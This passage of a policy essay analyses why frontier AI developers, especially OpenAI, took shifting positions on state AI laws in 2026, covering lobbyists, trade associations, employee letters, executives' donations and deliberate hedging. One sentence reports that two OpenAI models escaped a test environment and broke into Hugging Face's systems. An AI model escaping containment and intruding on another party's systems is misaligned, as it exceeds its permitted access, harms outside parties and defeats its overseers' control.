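The largest donors to the Leading the Future network include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. The AI policy newsletter Transformer reported in *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* that another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act. Attributing the network's views to "the AI industry" would miss this disagreement among its backers.

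Lobbyists may also influence what their employers want. For *The Business of America Is Lobbying* (2015), the political scientist Lee Drutman interviewed corporate lobbyists and found that executives often depend on them to explain which bills matter and why. Lobbyists' budgets depend on finding new threats and opportunities, so companies that start lobbying tend to continue. By May 2026, a quarter of all federal lobbyists worked at least partly on AI, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. If Drutman is right, some of an AI company's positions began as advice from its lobbyists, and the company might not have reached them by itself.

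### How consistent teams can produce a contradictory company

A company can contradict itself even if everyone who works there is consistent. In a hypothetical developer, three teams vote on three statements:

- P: developers can foresee catastrophic harm;
- Q: whoever can foresee harm should pay for it;
- R: developers should pay for catastrophic harm.

The teams agree that R is true if P and Q are both true, and false otherwise.

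| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legal | Yes | No | No |
| Commercial | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The legal team thinks a developer can foresee an AI catastrophe, but that whoever misused the model should pay for it. The commercial team thinks people should pay for harm they can foresee, but that nobody can foresee an AI catastrophe. Both teams therefore reject developer liability. A majority within the company accepts that a developer can foresee a catastrophe and that people should pay for harm they can foresee. Together, these claims imply that the developer should be liable, but the majority rejects that conclusion.

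If this developer followed the majority on each question, it would publish research on catastrophic risks, tell legislators that people should be held responsible for harm they can foresee, and lobby against a liability bill. Outsiders would probably call it hypocritical, although no team holds contradictory views.

The company could avoid the contradiction by voting only on P and Q and working out R from the results, which would lead it to support liability, or by voting only on R, which would lead it to oppose liability. A chief executive who knew the teams' views could therefore get either answer by choosing what the teams vote on, so a company's leaders can still act deliberately when its teams disagree.

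In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting method can always give complete and consistent answers if it accepts every combination of consistent views, gives all voters equal weight and treats all questions in the same way. Most companies give up equal weight by letting the chief executive overrule everyone else. But a chief executive has time to settle only a few disputes, which may not include one over a state bill.

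Such contradictions need not be rare. Each team can hold four consistent combinations of views on P and Q, so three teams can combine their views in 64 ways, six of which produce the contradiction in the table. If teams chose at random, the contradiction would arise about 9% of the time, approaching 25% as the number of teams grew. Real teams do not choose at random, but they often disagree for different reasons, as the legal and commercial teams do here.

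### OpenAI's positions in 2026

OpenAI changed its public position on state AI laws several times in five months.

| 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| April | Backed SB 3444, with its liability shield |
| May | Rejected the shield and endorsed SB 315, with its yearly audits |
| June | Published a federal plan that rejected "blanket" safe harbors |
| July | Praised the California, New York and Illinois laws and warned states against going much further |
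| August | Asked California to strengthen SB 53 |

OpenAI publicly withdrew its support for the shield in May, when Caitlin Niedermeyer, who had testified for SB 3444, told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She wrote that OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help states and the federal government adopt similar safety rules, and that some people had mistaken its silence about the safe harbor for an endorsement. She did not renounce the rest of the bill in the passage that Transformer published, but Transformer later reported that OpenAI had stopped supporting the bill altogether.

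Niedermeyer's account fits the known part of her April testimony, which criticised differing state requirements. Her claim that OpenAI had no view on the shield is harder to believe. Protection from lawsuits was the main thing the bill offered developers, and Transformer reported that the bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI". Munis reported that an OpenAI spokesperson had also defended the bill's approach in April without excluding the shield. Even if Niedermeyer is right about what OpenAI meant, she does not explain why it did not object to the shield at the time.

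OpenAI lost little by giving up the liability shield, because the sponsor had already said in April that the final bill was unlikely to include sweeping liability relief. Endorsing SB 315 was a larger concession. It appears to have been the first time OpenAI supported mandatory outside audits in a state bill. Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* that both OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly endorsed the bill before the legislature passed it. SB 315 began as SB 3261, which Anthropic already supported in April when OpenAI backed the competing bill.

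The June federal plan followed from this change. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) presented the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the start of a national framework, though OpenAI had asked for an alternative to California's law less than a year earlier.

OpenAI had moved from backing a liability shield to accepting existing liability, but it had not become an advocate of liability and still preferred rules that apply before harm. In July, Lehane wrote that stronger federal testing could shift AI safety towards preventing harm, "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward". He also warned states against "policy creep" beyond safety frameworks, incident reports and audits. OpenAI's preference for rules that apply before harm is compatible with accepting existing liability, and it has been much more stable than the company's position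 on liability.

In July, two of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. California's law did not require OpenAI to report this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August, OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor models for dangerous conduct during training and testing. It defined this conduct narrowly, as getting past another party's security and compromising that party's confidential information. Such a rule would not cover the hospital attack in the earlier example, because that attack involved a model already on sale.

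Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes a more cynical explanation in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the monitoring could impose costs on smaller developers and give OpenAI a "moat", although he thought the safeguards might also be necessary. OpenAI itself warned Governor Newsom in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". Kimura's objection would apply mainly if California later extended the duties to smaller companies, because SB 53's heavier requirements cover only developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

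OpenAI was already paying for stronger security, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A law requiring measures that a company has already decided to pay for adds little to its expenses, but may add a lot to a rival's. OpenAI had not said whether it would monitor its models during training if California did not require it, so outsiders could not tell how much the proposed law would add to its expenses.

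### Trade associations that oppose their members' positions

A trade association has to take one position for companies that may have little in common. Anthropic and OpenAI have both joined TechNet, which represents technology executives. TechNet announced Anthropic's membership together with that of Rover, an online pet care marketplace, and OpenAI's together with that of a self-driving truck developer.

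Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, but TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The same happened in Illinois with SB 315. Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the bill when TechNet's representative told a Senate committee on May 20, 2026, that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Anthropic had also asked for changes to the bill, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, and the amendments made that week clarified who could carry out an audit. Anthropic and TechNet may therefore have shared some concerns, although only Anthropic endorsed the result. It is unclear whether Anthropic or OpenAI was still a TechNet member by then.

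Other associations went further. NetChoice (2026) urged an Illinois House committee to reject the bill or remove the audits, arguing that neither the auditors companies would have to hire nor the standards for the audits existed yet. After the bill passed, the Computer & Communications Industry Association's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) asked Governor JB Pritzker to veto it. The association wanted Illinois to follow Virginia, which had ordered a study of whether independent checks on AI were feasible before requiring any.

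NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* calls the argument about missing auditors weak, because the audits do not start until 2028, which leaves time to train auditors and write standards. The endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic also weaken the argument, since both companies would have to hire these auditors and would have little reason to support a requirement they thought impossible to meet.

NetChoice ended its testimony by noting that its views did not necessarily represent those of its members. A member company can use such a disclaimer to deny responsibility for lobbying that its dues help fund. The disclaimer can also be accurate, because an association has to weigh its members' wishes against one another.

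For example, an association might have 50 members that each pay $100,000 a year in dues. Two support a bill, five oppose it and the other 43 do not care. If members leave when the association takes the other side, it would lose $200,000 a year by opposing the bill and $500,000 by supporting it. It would therefore oppose the bill even though 45 of its 50 members have no objection, and its position would be weak evidence of what any particular member wanted.

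Google may have had a similar conflict. It has belonged to CCIA, which asked for the veto of SB 315 in June, and in July the head of its AI laboratory, Demis Hassabis, published a plan to regulate frontier AI. Google is not known to have taken its own position on the bill. Hassabis runs a research organisation inside a larger company that also sells advertising and cloud computing, so his priorities may differ from those of Google's lobbyists. He may also have supported federal rules while opposing a state law, which would not be a contradiction.

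Companies sometimes publicly disagree with their trade associations. In 2009, Apple left the U.S. Chamber of Commerce because the Chamber opposed limits on greenhouse gases, while Nike gave up its board seat but remained a member. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have left TechNet or publicly asked it to change its position on either state law.

### Employees who disagree with their employers

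In August 2024, two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that the company's opposition to SB 1047 disappointed but did not surprise them. The next month, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and xAI urged Newsom to sign the bill, which OpenAI, Google and Meta had objected to. The letter is good evidence of disagreement inside these companies, but not of how widespread it was, because people who opposed the bill had no similar letter to sign and former employees could speak with less risk to their careers.

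A larger group of AI insiders, 1,134 by The Next Web's count, signed an open letter in July 2026 called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government for a way to slow the AI race. One of them, a Google DeepMind employee, still wanted the government to intervene after OpenAI had paused some of its training. The employee thought only the leading companies were in a position to slow down, and asked whether xAI would ever do so voluntarily.

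Employees disagreed less clearly with their employers in the 2026 letter than in the letter on SB 1047. Several chief executives endorsed a slower pace in September, so the signatories may have been saying what their leaders already thought or would soon accept. The letter was also about the speed of AI development, not who should pay for harm. Over 1,000 signatures is a lot for a small research community, but Google and Microsoft alone employ hundreds of thousands of people.

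Employees can also pressure a company privately. OpenAI staff complained to its global affairs team about SB 3444 and the company's links to Leading the Future, according to Transformer. One employee described a tense meeting in May where staff pressed Lehane, who leads that team, to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC. On June 1, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) stated that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI".

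Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher at OpenAI, was pleased that staff could now show the statement to congressional aides. Some employees were evidently worried that legislators would mistake the super PAC's views for the company's.

This is the best evidence that disagreement among employees changed what a frontier developer said in public. But when the employees complained, outsiders were also condemning SB 3444 and reporters were asking about the super PAC, so OpenAI might have published the same statement if its employees had said nothing.

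### Executives' political donations

Brockman and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future in 2025 and the same amount to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. OpenAI says they gave the money in a personal capacity and that the company has never donated to a super PAC or candidate.

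Leading the Future and OpenAI both want federal law to replace state laws on frontier AI, but they have differed, most clearly over Alex Bores. The network spent millions to keep him out of Congress while OpenAI was proposing his RAISE Act as a model for federal legislation.

Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, reported that seven OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC set up partly to counter Brockman's side. Mission Local reported that two OpenAI workers had given the group $205,000, so nearly all of the money may have come from them. The Brockmans' $25 million is about 116 times what the seven employees gave. If money determined a company's external influence, its president would matter far more than its researchers, whatever most of the staff believed.

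Executives' donations sometimes match company policy. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reported that Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a super PAC that favours AI safety rules. Anthropic had already funded the allied Public First Action. It is less clear whether Musk's position conflicts with xAI's. He endorsed SB 1047, and xAI later sued over California's training-data law, but someone can support a safety bill and still object to revealing trade secrets.

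OpenAI's account of its distance from Leading the Future is incomplete. Lehane advised on creating the network, and he told WIRED that he had advised Brockman on political spending "in a very general way", according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. In May 2026, Nathan Leamer, who runs the network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, told Transformer in a text message that OpenAI was one of four entities that funded his project. He later said that the corporate funders "all have a say". The network denied that OpenAI had ever given it money, and OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to or been involved with Build American AI.

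Leamer may have used "OpenAI" loosely to mean Brockman. That would support the company's denial of funding, but it would also show that someone working for the network distinguished Brockman from OpenAI less carefully than the company does. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, calls the network Lehane's "brainchild" and accuses OpenAI of trying to create a buffer between itself and the super PAC.

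The network's positions later moved closer to OpenAI's. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 after the legislature had passed it, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act despite its campaign against Bores. OpenAI or Brockman may have influenced the network. The network may also have been responding to the laws' popularity, since endorsing a bill after it has passed carries almost no political risk.

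### Whether the conflicts are deliberate

A company might want its positions to conflict. It could support a popular bill in its own name while its trade association tries to defeat it, or let an executive fund candidates whom the company could not openly support. Legislators would thank the company for backing the bill, and the bill might still fail. Philip Morris did something similar in 2001, when it publicly declined to back a House tobacco bill while its public relations firm apparently wrote material promoting the bill.

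How attractive it is for a company to support a bill publicly while opposing it through a trade association depends on how much the bill would cost the company. In a hypothetical example, a company can reduce a bill's chance of passing by five percentage points, either by opposing it openly or by opposing it through an association. Public support earns the company $10 million in goodwill and does not affect the bill's chances. Open opposition costs it $15 million in reputational damage. If it supports the bill publicly but opposes it through an association, there is a 30% chance that someone will expose the contradiction, which would cost the company $50 million.

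| Strategy | Expected gain if the rule costs $700 million a year | Expected gain if the rule costs $20 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Support the bill openly | $10 million | $10 million |
| Oppose it openly | $20 million | −$14 million |
| Support it publicly, oppose it through an association | $30 million | −$4 million |

Hedging is the best strategy against the expensive rule because reducing its chance of passing by five percentage points is worth $35 million to the company. If the chance of exposure rose above 50%, open opposition would be better. Against the cheap rule, the same reduction is worth only $1 million, so the company does best to support the bill and ask its association not to get involved.

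Companies therefore have more reason to hedge over liability than over disclosure. But the clearest conflicts between frontier developers and TechNet were over SB 53 and SB 315, which would cost large developers little, so deliberate hedging is less likely in those cases unless the companies feared that mandatory audits would lead to much stricter rules. There is no known conflict of this kind over a strict liability bill, mainly because few legislators have proposed one and the companies have rarely stated a view.

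Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, objects to the inconsistency whatever its cause. He wrote in the *Guardian* that companies could not complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails", according to The Next Web. He pointed out that some of the companies asking for regulation in August 2026 had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. Whether a company is disorganised or calculating, legislators still have to decide how far to trust its promises.

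### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations lead to different expectations about how a company will behave.

| | If the company is divided | If it is hedging deliberately |
|---|---|---|
| Its association opposes a bill it supports | It may object once leaders notice or employees complain | It stays quiet and remains a member |
| Its position changes | After people arrive, leave or gain influence | After the costs or a bill's chances change |
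| Its private lobbying differs from its public statements | In both directions, depending on who is lobbying | Mostly in the direction that saves it money |

The companies' apparent silence about TechNet is consistent with hedging. It is also consistent with indifference, because legislators in Illinois already knew that OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, and the companies might have lost TechNet's help on taxes or immigration if they had quarreled with it. OpenAI publicly distanced itself from Leading the Future after employees complained, as a divided company might. But it did not mention Lehane's part in creating the network, and a company that wanted only to correct a misunderstanding would have had little reason to leave that out.

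A change of personnel cannot explain OpenAI's new positions. Lehane signed the 2025 letter that asked for an alternative to California's rules, and praised those rules a year later. Niedermeyer both testified for SB 3444 and disavowed its liability shield. If internal politics caused the change, other employees must have gained influence over the people who already ran the company's lobbying.

Costs and the bills' chances of passing explain some of the timing. SB 3444 was failing when OpenAI rejected its liability shield, and OpenAI was already paying for stronger security when it asked California to require more. These factors explain the endorsement of SB 315 less well, because the bill's audits had not become cheaper. OpenAI may have expected the bill to pass anyway and endorsed it to gain goodwill while giving up almost nothing. The Illinois House did pass it unanimously. Yet OpenAI told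 Transformer that it would do all it could to get the bill enacted, which is more than it needed to promise if it only wanted to be on the winning side.

The evidence about private lobbying is thin and mixed. Anthropic's confidential draft was weaker than its published framework, as the hedging explanation predicts. On SB 1047, however, Amodei says he phoned Newsom to repeat the cautious support he had given in writing, which would mean Anthropic's private position matched its public one. Newsom is not known to have confirmed this account.

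Federal lobbying reports cannot settle the question, because a company must list the bills it lobbied on each quarter but not whether it supported or opposed them. If Congress required companies and trade associations to disclose their positions and the changes they requested, anyone could compare a company's private requests with its public statements.
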